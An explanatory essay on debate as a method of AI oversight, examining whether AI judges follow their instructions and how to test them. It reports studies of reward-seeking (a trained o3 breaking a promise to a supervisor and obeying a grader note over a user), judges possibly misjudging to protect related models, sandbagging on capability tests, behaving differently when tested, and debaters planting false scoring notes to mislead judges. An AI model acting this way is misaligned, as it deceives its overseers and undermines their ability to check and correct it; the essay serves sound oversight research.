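The judge of middling ability was the least likely to check claims. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the visual puzzles alone, yet it checked claims in 91% of the visual-puzzle debates it judged correctly. A judge can follow an instruction to check someone else's work without being able to do the task itself. These are only a few judges, and they saw different debaters, but the results suggest that developers should measure how reliably a model follows instructions directly rather than infer it from the model's general ability.

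### When the debaters get stronger too

A developer who upgrades the judge will usually be upgrading the debaters as well. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the contest between them changes. They had models from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o play both roles in debates, and counted a correct verdict as a win for the judge and a wrong one as a win for the debaters. They then gave each model separate ratings as a judge and as a debater, using the Elo system from chess. If the judge's rating is *J* and the debaters' is *D*, the judge's chance of being right is

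1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

With equal ratings, the judge is right half the time. With a lead of 400 points, it is right 91% of the time.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, which they used as a measure of general capability. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but they were no better at getting judges to choose wrong answers. The same model argued both sides, so a more capable one made a better case for the right answer as well as the wrong one. The results were similar for reading comprehension and logic puzzles. On a set of yes-or-no questions, capability made little difference to how well models judged or how often they got judges to choose wrong answers.

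This is encouraging because it suggests that a developer could improve the judge without better debaters cancelling out the gain. The judges may have improved partly because stronger models already knew more of the answers, but that can't easily explain the improvement on the reading questions, where the judges could not see the text.

#### What happens as the gap widens

Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how well weaker models could oversee much stronger ones. They considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so if two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time. The researchers chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

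When the strongest model was 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated success rate of oversight by debate was 51.7%. The estimates for three other oversight games were much lower, at 13.5% for finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code, and 9.4% for a war game in which an AI tries to escape. But a judge guessing at random is right in half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Debate is therefore barely better than chance at this gap, and its success rate approaches 50% as the gap widens.

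These figures are rough. The models in the experiment spanned only 274 points, so the estimate for a gap of 400 assumes that the trends continue beyond the data. The experiment used only twenty questions of each type, and its models are now old. Engels and colleagues measured accuracy, so a judge could have gained rating points by knowing more, without following its instructions any better.

They also prompted their debaters instead of training them to win. The flat trend for debaters would probably not hold under such training, since the critic in the August 2026 experiment learned to win by misleading a fixed judge. Engels and colleagues note that the trend could also fail because they assume the two debaters oppose each other, while advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

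### Should the judge be related to the debaters?

The strongest available judge will often be the same model as the debaters, or a closely related one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, every judge was a smaller or older model from the debaters' developer. The largest gain came when Claude Opus 4.5 judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.6, so debate can work when the judge and debaters are related. But the study didn't test unrelated judges, which might have done better.

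#### Favouring its own work

Many studies outside debate have found self-preference, where a judge rates its own answers too highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every AI judge it tested ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges ranked them. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

Better instructions may not help much either. Removing the written marking criteria did not weaken the bias, which on its own shows only that the criteria weren't causing it. But the paper also cites earlier work that found self-preference even with fully objective criteria, and concludes that changing the criteria is not an effective remedy.

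The evidence is mixed. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favoured their own answers, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference. An earlier study had found that the same model strongly favoured its own programming answers but disfavoured its own medical ones. *CAREBench* (2026), which used leading models to grade responses on child safety, found no strong sign that they favoured responses from their own model families.

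A judge may favour its own family's answers because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses how hard it is to separate this from bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tried to remove the effect of answer quality by subtracting human ratings of the same answers and the average preference of judges from other families. What remained was very small for all three families it tested and could easily have been chance.

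Self-preference is probably a minor problem in the usual form of debate, where copies of one model argue both sides. Any bias the judge has toward that model's writing should help both sides equally. Self-preference would matter more if different models debated each other, or if one side's argument sounded more like what the judge would have written.

#### Making the same mistakes

Shared mistakes are a bigger concern. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, even after accounting for accurate models agreeing more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate or shared a developer or architecture. The paper acknowledges that some of this agreement may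 be harmless, because accurate models may share a preference for wrong answers that are nearly right.

Suppose a false claim survives a debate only if both the opposing debater and the judge miss the flaw. If each independently misses 10% of flaws, 1% of false claims survive. If the judge instead misses 60% of the flaws that the debater missed, 6% survive, even though each still misses 10% of flaws overall. A developer may not notice, because the debaters and the judge all agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same error, no contradiction reveals it.

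This matters most when the judge is instructed to look for flaws independently. Even an unrelated judge would accept the claim if it were told to accept whatever both debaters accept.

#### The case for the strongest judge

A strong judge is more likely to understand a subtle refutation and to notice when a rule applies. It also keeps the capability gap between judge and debaters small, and Engels and colleagues estimate that debate works best when this gap is small. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the order of the arguments misled the small models most.

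However, the strongest judge may share the debaters' blind spots, and it may already know the answer, in which case the debate adds little. It is also the model that developers have the least reason to trust. Debate is meant to check a system whose honesty is in doubt, and a copy of that system can't establish that it is honest. Buhl and colleagues worry that separate runs of an agent might coordinate without communicating because they are based on the same model. They make this point about the agent's runs, but it would also apply to a judge built on that model.

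A strong model from a different developer would probably avoid some of these problems, but not all, because capable models make similar mistakes. For now, the best reason to prefer a stronger judge is that experiments have already shown how weak judges fail, while the dangers of a very strong judge are still mostly predictions.

### Deliberate misjudging

The most serious of those predictions is that a judge might correctly identify which debater should win under its instructions but choose the other to serve a goal of its own, such as protecting a related model from retraining or rewarding debaters that share its goals. Training would then steadily reinforce the wrong behaviour, and the judge's explanations could still look sound.

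No published experiment appears to have observed an AI judge deliberately misjudging a debate. This is weak evidence that judges don't do this, because debate experiments so far have mostly measured accuracy and were not designed to detect deliberate misjudgment.

The closest evidence comes from outside debate. Gupta and colleagues found that judges became somewhat more lenient after reading that their verdicts had consequences for the model they were judging. They call this "evaluation faking", but their results don't establish that the judges intended to protect the model. On borderline answers to the HarmBench prompts, all three judges were less lenient when the model was threatened with permanent removal than when it was threatened with retraining. A judge trying to protect the model should have been more lenient under the threat of removal.

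#### Is a weak judge safe because it can't scheme?

Buhl and colleagues suggest a developer could rule out deliberate misjudging by showing that the judge isn't capable of it. To misjudge deliberately, a model has to understand what its verdicts will be used for, work out which wrong verdicts would serve its goal, and avoid getting caught. If tests of deception and of planning towards a goal show that it can't do these things, its mistakes aren't deliberate, though they may still be systematic.

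The authors say it is an open question whether this argument will work for sufficiently capable judges. One difficulty is that a judge has to understand how deception works to catch a debater that is misleading it. In the Mafia games that Engels and colleagues ran, more capable models were better both at detecting a hidden killer and at being one, although detection improved faster. A developer who chooses a judge for its skill at catching liars may therefore also be choosing one that could lie well. A model that can deceive might also deliberately do badly on the tests meant to show that it can't.

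If the argument fails, Buhl and colleagues hope that the measures they propose for the debaters will also work on the judge. The main one is to gather evidence that a model isn't holding back during training by avoiding high-reward strategies. For instance, a developer might check that the trained model does at least as well as the best of many attempts by a trusted model. The other is to keep training the model while it is in use, so that its behaviour can't drift far from what earns a reward.

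This hope is reasonable, but the measures used on the debaters work only if the reward is mostly right, and the judge normally provides that reward. To apply them to the judge, a developer would need another source of correct verdicts, such as people who decide a sample of the debates. The judge would then have an incentive to be honest on any debate that a person might also decide. But if it could identify debates that people would never check, such as those too long or technical for them, it could behave differently on those.

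### A judge that serves its grader

A judge could also knowingly ignore its instructions without planning to help the debaters. It might give more weight to what earned high scores in training than to what its prompt says. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this tendency in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An automated grader scored the model's outputs during that run.

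A model that wants to please its grader usually behaves just like one that wants to help its users, because the grader usually rewards helpful work. The researchers separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the preferences were the other way round.
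2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could complete the work only by breaking the promise.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke it.

The copies from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For copies from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

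The researchers saw the same trend with preferences unrelated to ethics, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across fourteen coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When two of these other authorities conflicted, training changed little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

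The increase was small or uncertain on some of the coding tests, and the researchers can't rule out that something in the documents made the grader's wishes more persuasive. OpenAI's safety training might also have reduced the effect. The study did not test judges, and Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may seek reward in one kind of task but not in another.

#### What this would mean for a debate judge

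Suppose a developer trains a judge by rewarding it for matching human verdicts, and people tend to favour the longer speech. The prompt tells the judge to ignore length. A judge that aims to follow its instructions will try to do so, but one that aims to maximise its score will favour the longer speech because it expects that people did. The second judge understands the instruction but has learned that following it leads to a lower score.

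The developer could avoid that conflict by rewarding the judge for applying the written rules, and by using many different sets of rules so that no single habit always earns the reward. Even then, the judge might follow its instructions only while it believed it was being scored on doing so. More training of this kind could make the judge better at applying rules but also make its obedience depend more on that belief.

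Debaters might also be able to exploit such a judge. In one transcript from the study, which the researchers chose as a striking example, a user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 disregarded the user and followed the note. A debater could similarly put a false note about scoring in its speech. A judge too weak to think about graders would probably ignore the note, while a more capable one might believe it.

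## How can one test whether a judge follows its instructions?

A developer who wants to know whether a judge follows its instructions has to change something and see whether the verdicts change as the instructions require. Measuring accuracy on ordinary debates isn't enough, because a judge can be right while ignoring its instructions. Six tests are useful, and each catches failures that the others miss. Most of the published examples come from AI judges outside debate.

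### Change a rule

A developer can write two prompts that differ in one rule, work out which verdicts should change, and then have the judge decide the same transcripts under each prompt. If 15% of the verdicts should change and 5% do, roughly as Alloula and colleagues found for safety policies, the judge makes at most about a third of the required changes, since some of the verdicts that changed may be ones that should have stayed the same.

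*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge by having it mark medical answers against a criterion and then against its opposite. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The judge was a small, older model. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may not have been true opposites.

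The researchers also kept the criterion fixed and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The verdict flipped as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. This judge responded poorly to changes in the answer as well as changes in the criterion, so its trouble wasn't specific to following instructions. A test that changes the criterion should therefore be paired with one that changes only the case being judged.

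#### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to test the instruction that one refuted point is enough. All the numbers here are invented.

1. Write two prompts that differ in one sentence. Under the strict rule, a debater loses if the opponent refutes any of their points. Under the balance rule, the judge ignores refuted points and decides on the rest.
2. Collect 400 debates in which exactly one debater had a point refuted. In 100 of them, that debater still has the stronger case on the remaining points, so the two rules pick different winners. In the other 300, both rules pick the same winner.
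3. Have several people decide the winner under each rule without seeing the judge's verdicts, and replace any debate on which they disagree.
4. Run the judge five times on every debate under each prompt, and take the majority verdict. Repeat this with one of the prompts to see how often verdicts change when nothing else does.
5. Compare the verdicts with the labels.

The table shows the results for the 100 debates where the rules disagree.

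| Verdict under strict rule | Verdict under balance rule | Debates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35 | The judge followed both rules |
| Wrong | Right | 55 | The judge weighed the remaining points both times |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | The judge punished the refuted point both times |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Confusion or chance |

The judge made 35% of the required changes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 45%. It followed the balance rule in 90 debates but the strict rule in only 43. If nine verdicts also changed among the other 300 debates, where none should have, a developer who only counted changes would find 46 across all 400 debates. Dividing that by the 100 required changes would overestimate the judge's compliance at 46%. If 3% of verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated, those nine changes are probably noise.

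To find out what went wrong in the 55 debates, the developer can ask the judge, in a fresh conversation, whether either debater had a point refuted. If it usually identifies the point, it can recognise a refutation but doesn't apply the rule. If it usually can't, rewording the rule probably won't help.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, used a follow-up question to test judges that checked factual claims. The prompt told the judges to answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways, forbade them to pick a side in such cases and gave three examples. Four judges still picked a side on 21% to 48% of 150 such claims. When Xu asked again in a fresh context, two of them recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. Nobody had independently checked the "conflicting" labels, so some of these errors may be labelling mistakes. But the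 result suggests that a judge can recognise that a rule's condition is met and still not follow the rule.

A rule change tests only the rule that changed. It can also make a judge look worse than it will be in use, if the judge applies the real rule well and struggles only with the substitute. Even then, the developer learns that the judge may be relying on a habit that happens to match the real rule.

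### Use an arbitrary rule

A judge may fail to follow a rule because it can't apply the rule or because its training favours a different one. To distinguish these causes, the developer can substitute a rule that no model's training is likely to favour or oppose, as the safety experiments did with the ball-sports policy. In a debate, this could be "the debater who asks the last question wins". A program can work out the right verdicts, and the developer can measure the share the judge gets right.

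If the judge in the worked example got 98% right under the arbitrary rule, it could evidently read a transcript and apply a rule to it. Its failure under the strict rule might come from its training. But finding the last question, as the arbitrary rule requires, is much easier than deciding whether a point was refuted, so a fair comparison needs an arbitrary rule that is about as hard to apply as the strict one. One candidate is "a debater loses if the opponent rejects one of their analogies", although people would have to label those debates. Success on an arbitrary rule doesn't show that a judge will apply a rule that conflicts with its training.

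### Change an irrelevant detail

A developer can make matched pairs of transcripts or prompts that differ only in something the judge is instructed to ignore, such as the debaters' names or the speaking order. The judge should give the same verdict on both. *Judge AI* (Posner, 2026) reports a test of this kind on legal cases. Making a defendant more sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, influenced human judges but not the AI models.

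Liu and colleagues made matched pairs of debates by rewriting one side's speeches and keeping the opponent's word for word. This isolates the effect of the rewriting, but the opponent is still replying to the original speech and can't point out a fallacy added later. A test like this may therefore overstate how well the fallacy would work in a live debate.

McNemar's test shows whether verdicts shifted in one direction by more than chance would explain. It uses only the pairs in which the verdict changed. If *b* verdicts moved towards one side and *c* moved the other way, the statistic is

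(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose a developer lengthens one side's speeches in 400 debates without adding content. Thirty verdicts move towards the longer side and twelve move away from it. McNemar's test statistic is (30 − 12)²/(30 + 12), or about 7.7. If verdicts were equally likely to move in either direction, a value that large would occur less than once in 100 tests.

Small tests can miss a real shift. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) points out that a test with 24 pairs needs at least six verdicts to change, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% threshold. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. A test needs more changes when they go both ways, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimates that its comparisons on 400 pairs required roughly 40 to 50 changes. A developer who finds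 no significant shift should report how large a shift the test could have detected, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) does.

McNemar's test detects only a net shift in verdicts, so it misses changes that cancel out. If 50 verdicts move one way and 50 the other, the statistic is zero, although a quarter of the 400 verdicts changed. This matters in debate because a debater could learn which cases the detail helps in and use it only there. The developer should also report the total share of changed verdicts, minus the share that changes when the judge rereads the same transcript.

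### Plant a violation

A developer can test this by inserting into a debate transcript a fault that the instructions require the judge to act on, such as a fabricated quotation, and making a control transcript with a harmless edit in the same place. The judge's score is the share of faults it acts on minus the share of controls it wrongly penalises. A judge that penalises 90% of the fabricated quotations and 85% of the genuine ones scores only 5 percentage points, because it mostly penalises quotations whether or not they are genuine.

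*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) shows why the controls are needed. Judges that saw only an AI agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't distinguish correct records from those with errors that left the answer unchanged. When judges saw the full record, including the patient data the agent had retrieved, their discrimination score was 0.75, where zero means they can't tell faulty records from correct ones. Changing the instructions moved the score by at most 0.10. So before concluding that a debate judge ignored its rules, a developer should check that the transcript contained enough information to apply them.

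*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* credits a judge with catching a fault only if it finds the fault for the right reason. A test should also check whether the judge's verdict reflects the faults it found. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an AI auditor of research packages flagged one kind of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the score as far as its marking scheme required. A debate judge would make the same mistake if it noted a false quotation and then ruled for the debater who used it.

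Some of the planted faults should be omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that judges of clinical notes were much better at checking what a note contained than at noticing what was missing. If debate judges share this weakness, they will have trouble applying the rule that an unanswered objection stands. A developer could delete only a debater's reply to an objection and see whether the verdict changes.

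Planted faults reveal only the weaknesses the developer thought of, and they may be cruder than anything a trained debater would write.

### Make the rules and the prior disagree

In ordinary debates with known answers, obeying the rules and guessing from prior knowledge usually lead to the same verdict. The developer can choose debates where they don't:

1. Ask the judge each question several times without a debate, and keep the questions it always answers the same way.
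2. For each one, write or select a debate in which the judge's preferred answer should lose under the rules, for example because its defender leaves a decisive objection unanswered.
3. Choose the questions so that the preferred answer is true in half the debates and false in the other half.
4. Measure how often the judge gives the verdict the rules require.

In this set, a judge that always follows the rules and one that always votes from its prior are both right about the question half the time, even though the second never follows the rules.

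A judge's prior beliefs can strongly affect its verdicts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports an experiment outside debate in which a judge checked answers for errors without seeing any source text. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it could see the question, but 20% when it saw the answer alone. Seeing the question apparently prompted the judge to think of its own answer and grade the given answer against it. A debate judge needs the question, but a developer could test for the influence of prior beliefs by replacing real names and places with invented ones and checking whether the verdict changes.

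The weakness of this test is that it uses questions on which the judge has a firm view, while debate is meant for harder questions.

### Search for failures

The other tests use transcripts that the developer chose. Debaters in training will look for speeches that make the judge fail, so the developer should look for them first. An attacking model writes speeches meant to make the judge break a particular rule, and revises them after seeing the verdicts. A program or a person must then check whether the judge broke the rule. Useful measures are the number of attempts before the first confirmed failure and how often the same trick works on new topics.

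Liu and colleagues ran a simple search for successful manipulations, regenerating manipulated debates until at least one AI judge changed its verdict. A more thorough search would train the attacker against the judge, much as debate training does.

The attacker will also find random errors. If a judge errs at random on 5% of readings, 1,000 attempts will produce about 50 apparent successes, most of which won't work again. The developer therefore needs to rerun the same judge several times on each apparent success. If the search finds nothing, that shows only that this attacker failed in this many attempts, and a stronger debater might still succeed.

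### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose a judge breaks a rule in a share *p* of transcripts. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

If a judge has no failures in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, a debater with 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one failure.

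| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a failure in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To get the last figure below 5%, the developer would need about 58,000 trials without a failure. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. Running this many trials is realistic only for rules that a program can check, because each trial needs a known correct verdict.

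The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 transcripts cover only 30 stories and the judge's failures depend on the story, the test may be little more informative than 30 independent trials, for which the bound is 9.5%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* handles this by combining repeated runs into one majority verdict and treating all notes from a single medical consultation as one group.

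#### Why the bound doesn't carry over to new transcripts

The calculation assumes that the transcripts in use come from the same population as those in the test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms in 20 trials of an AI evaluator. It puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at 13.9%, and notes that this limit doesn't cover new kinds of case.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that the failure rate in use can exceed the rate in testing by up to *τ*, the total variation distance between the two populations of transcripts. This distance is the largest difference between any set of transcripts' probability in testing and its probability in use. If one transcript in 20 in use is of a kind the test never included, *τ* is at least 5%, and an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate rises to at least 5.1%.

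Debate training increases this difference, because successful tricks spread until most transcripts contain something the original test lacked. The distance may then approach 1, making the bound uninformative. The developer would have to keep testing the judge on recent transcripts, and each result would apply only to debaters like those in the transcripts tested.

#### Looking for near misses

A developer can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the judge came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for harmful answers from language models. They estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor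 of ten of the true risk.

The same method might work for judges. If a judge breaks a rule in two out of 100 readings of one transcript, its majority verdict won't reveal the problem, but those two readings identify a transcript where a failure might appear. Jones and colleagues assume that test and real queries come from the same population and that attackers don't adapt, so their method helps with rare failures but not with a debater that learns.

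### Can the judge's reasoning show whether it followed the rules?

A judge's written reasoning can reveal that it failed to follow its instructions, but can't prove that it followed them. In one debate from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, both debaters correctly described how a correct program worked, but the judge rejected it for a bug that didn't exist. The judge claimed that the program would overwrite the end of a list when an index was −1, but the preceding line of code prevents this. The judge also described two contradictory runs of one example, and neither matched the program's output. Someone skimming this explanation would see the judge tracing an example, as instructed, but running the program would have exposed the mistake immediately.

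Developers can edit a judge's reasoning to test whether it affects the verdict. They could change a passage to conclude that the other debater's point was refuted, and let the judge continue from there. If the verdict stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that passage. This test requires access to the full reasoning, which outsiders often lack. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) mostly studied models for which access to the reasoning was limited.

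Having another AI read a judge's reasoning may not help either. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, giving judges an agent's reasoning as well as its actions didn't improve their overall discrimination, and reduced their detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18. A plausible explanation might similarly mislead an AI that audits a debate judge.

#### Looking inside the model

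A model's internal activations might show things that its reasoning leaves out. The usual tool is a linear probe, which finds a direction in the activations that separates two kinds of input. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes to separate test prompts from ordinary conversations in six open-weight models. They averaged the differences in activations over 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and scored new prompts along the resulting direction.

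At the best layer of every model, the probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts did not mention being tested, and the probe's scores were almost unrelated to whether a response mentioned it. Adding the direction to the activations made some models mention testing more often. The probe may have partly detected the style of benchmark questions, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats.

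A similar probe could check whether a debate judge has registered that a point was refuted. If the information is present but the verdict doesn't reflect it, the judge probably understood the debate but failed to apply the rule. For now, a probe that works 70% or 80% of the time can suggest where to look, but it can't certify that a judge follows its instructions.

### Would a judge behave differently if it recognised a test?

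If a judge follows its rules carefully only when it thinks someone is checking, even a perfect test result is weak evidence of how it judges the debates used for training. Adding more kinds of test might not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested. Every result then depends on that strategy, which limits what evaluators can learn from all the tests together.

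Models can often tell tests from ordinary use, but there is less evidence that this changes their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of twenty-five models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied, and a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues that found models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. Even so, Heidari and colleagues mention an evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

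These studies were not about judges, whose normal work is evaluation. Thoughts about grading and correct answers therefore don't show that a judge suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that routine reasoning about assessing an answer can resemble awareness of being tested. A judge may also treat every debate as a possible test, which would be reassuring if it then followed its written rules, but less so if it tried to guess what its own grader wanted.

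A judge can easily recognise a rule about who asks the last question as a test. Matched pairs are harder to recognise, because each transcript can look ordinary and only comparing the two reveals a failure. Developers could make tests even harder to recognise by editing transcripts from real training runs instead of writing new ones, and by keeping the prompt exactly as it is in training.

### What do existing benchmarks measure?

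Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compare oversight protocols by how strongly they reward honesty. Their measure, the agent score difference, is

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

where *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability it gives to the false answer when the AI argues for that. If a judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29.

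They argue that judge accuracy can be misleading. In their tests, a model free to choose its answer picked the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge that believed everything it heard would be over 90% accurate. ASD would expose this judge, because it would reward lies as much as the truth and so score zero. However, ASD would not expose a judge that disobeyed its instructions by ignoring the debate and answering from memory. If that judge gave the true answer a probability of 0.9, its ASD would be about 2.2.

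In a small experiment on 100 school mathematics problems, debate had the highest ASD of the protocols tested. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone. The experiment used one judge, GPT-4o mini, and models instructed to play honest and dishonest agents, so the results depend on how realistically the models played those parts.

Benchmarks for judges mostly measure something other than instruction-following. *JudgeBench*, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, one right and one wrong. Judges see each pair in both orders, and contradictory choices count as wrong. GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance, though newer models do much better. A judge could get full marks by solving the problems itself, regardless of its instructions.

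Tan and colleagues contrast their benchmark with LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can recognise which of two answers followed the user's instructions. A judge could do this well and still ignore the instructions in its own prompt.

The "Judge Card" proposed by Weng and colleagues comes closer. It reports how a judge responds to reworded and altered policies, along with details such as the model version and the number of repeated runs. Its summary score measures whether verdicts change in the right direction, but not whether enough of them change. If a hundred verdicts should change and only one does, in the right direction, the judge still gets the maximum on that part of the score.

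None of these benchmarks tests a judge on the same debate under several sets of rules, with the right verdict recorded for each. Recording those verdicts would take the most work, because people would have to agree on whether a point was refuted or whether a debater's claim not to know something was justified. Where they can't agree, the instruction may be too vague for any judge to follow reliably.

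## Which safeguards limit the harm from a judge that fails?

A safeguard can reduce a judge's systematic errors only if it uses something besides the judge's own verdicts. Having the judge reread a debate, or letting it decline to decide, mostly helps with random errors. If the judge confidently makes the same mistake every time, an opposing debater, a person or a program has to catch it, or the developer has to limit the system to tasks where the mistake does little damage. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards in debates.

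### Letting a debater block questions

If a developer already knows that a judge errs on certain kinds of question, a program can send those questions to people instead. Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. Errors in unknown places are harder to deal with. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who first proposed debate, described a possible method in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He had human judges in mind, but a developer could use the same steps with an AI judge. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false:

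1. The developer assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, without knowing which ones.
2. Bob chooses a rule for blocking questions. It may block no more than a share ε of them.
3. If the debate reaches a blocked question, Bob gives any answer he likes in place of the judge's.
4. The judge answers every other question as usual.

Suppose Alice makes a false argument that works only because the judge always misreads one kind of claim. An honest Bob blocks those claims, answers them correctly and wins. But a dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true argument. If Alice relies on one laboratory test to show that a well is safe to drink from, Bob can block the question of whether the laboratory did the test properly, and answer "no". Alice therefore needs more separate reasons than Bob can block. If both debaters are ideal, she wins exactly when her argument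 would still hold despite errors on any share ε of the questions.

Bob's rule has to cover far more questions than anyone could list, so Irving borrows a technique from cross-examination. Once the debaters have seen the main question, the developer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asks Cliff whether to block each question that comes up. The developer resets Cliff after every answer so that its choices can't shift as the debate goes on, and tests it on random questions to check that it doesn't block too many. Cliff has to plan for the whole debate before it starts, which Irving admits could be very hard.

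It is also unclear whether ε should be a share of everyday questions or of the more unusual ones that trained debaters steer towards. The developer can collect these unusual questions and define ε on them, but then has to assume that the judge gets nearly all of them right.

One commenter on the post worried that Bob could block too many questions. A single topic may make up far less than 1% of all questions, so with ε at 1%, Bob could block every question that bears on the dispute. Alice could then win only by proving her claim without the judge's help, so many true claims would lose along with the false ones. This objection looks sound if ε is a share of all possible questions, because in Irving's steps Bob chooses his rule after seeing the main question.

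The comments also discuss how to choose ε when many questions have no known answer. One option is to have teams of experts spend much longer on some of the questions and compare their answers with the usual ones. The other is to raise ε until debates stop being useful, then lower it a little. The second option doesn't show that ε is as large as the judge's real error rate. Irving's proposal is theoretical, and the post reports no experiments.

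### Letting the judge leave a debate undecided

Under the debate agenda that Anthropic and New York University drew up in 2023, a debate can end without a winner if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes this as a protection against obfuscated arguments, because the judge does not have to choose a side.

A judge can make fewer wrong decisions if it is allowed to leave unclear debates undecided. Suppose it finds 80% of debates clear and judges 95% of those correctly, but only 60% of the rest. If it has to decide every debate, it gets 12% of them wrong. If it leaves the unclear ones undecided, it gets 4% of all debates wrong and gives no verdict on 20%, which the developer can discard or pass to people. Weng and colleagues mention a similar method for AI judges outside debate, called Trust-or-Escalate. The judge abstains when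 its confidence is low, and the method has provable guarantees.

An undecided verdict protects whoever uses the answer, but it helps less in training. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and an undecided debate 0, a dishonest debater that confuses the judge scores 0, the same as it would on average if the judge guessed at random. The developer could count undecided debates as losses for the debater making the claim, but then the opponent would benefit from confusing the judge.

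For undecided verdicts to limit harm, the judge also has to follow the instruction to leave unclear debates undecided. In Xu's tests outside debate, judges often picked a side when instructed to answer "conflicting". A judge that is confidently wrong won't leave the debate undecided, so this safeguard does little to limit the harm from systematic errors.

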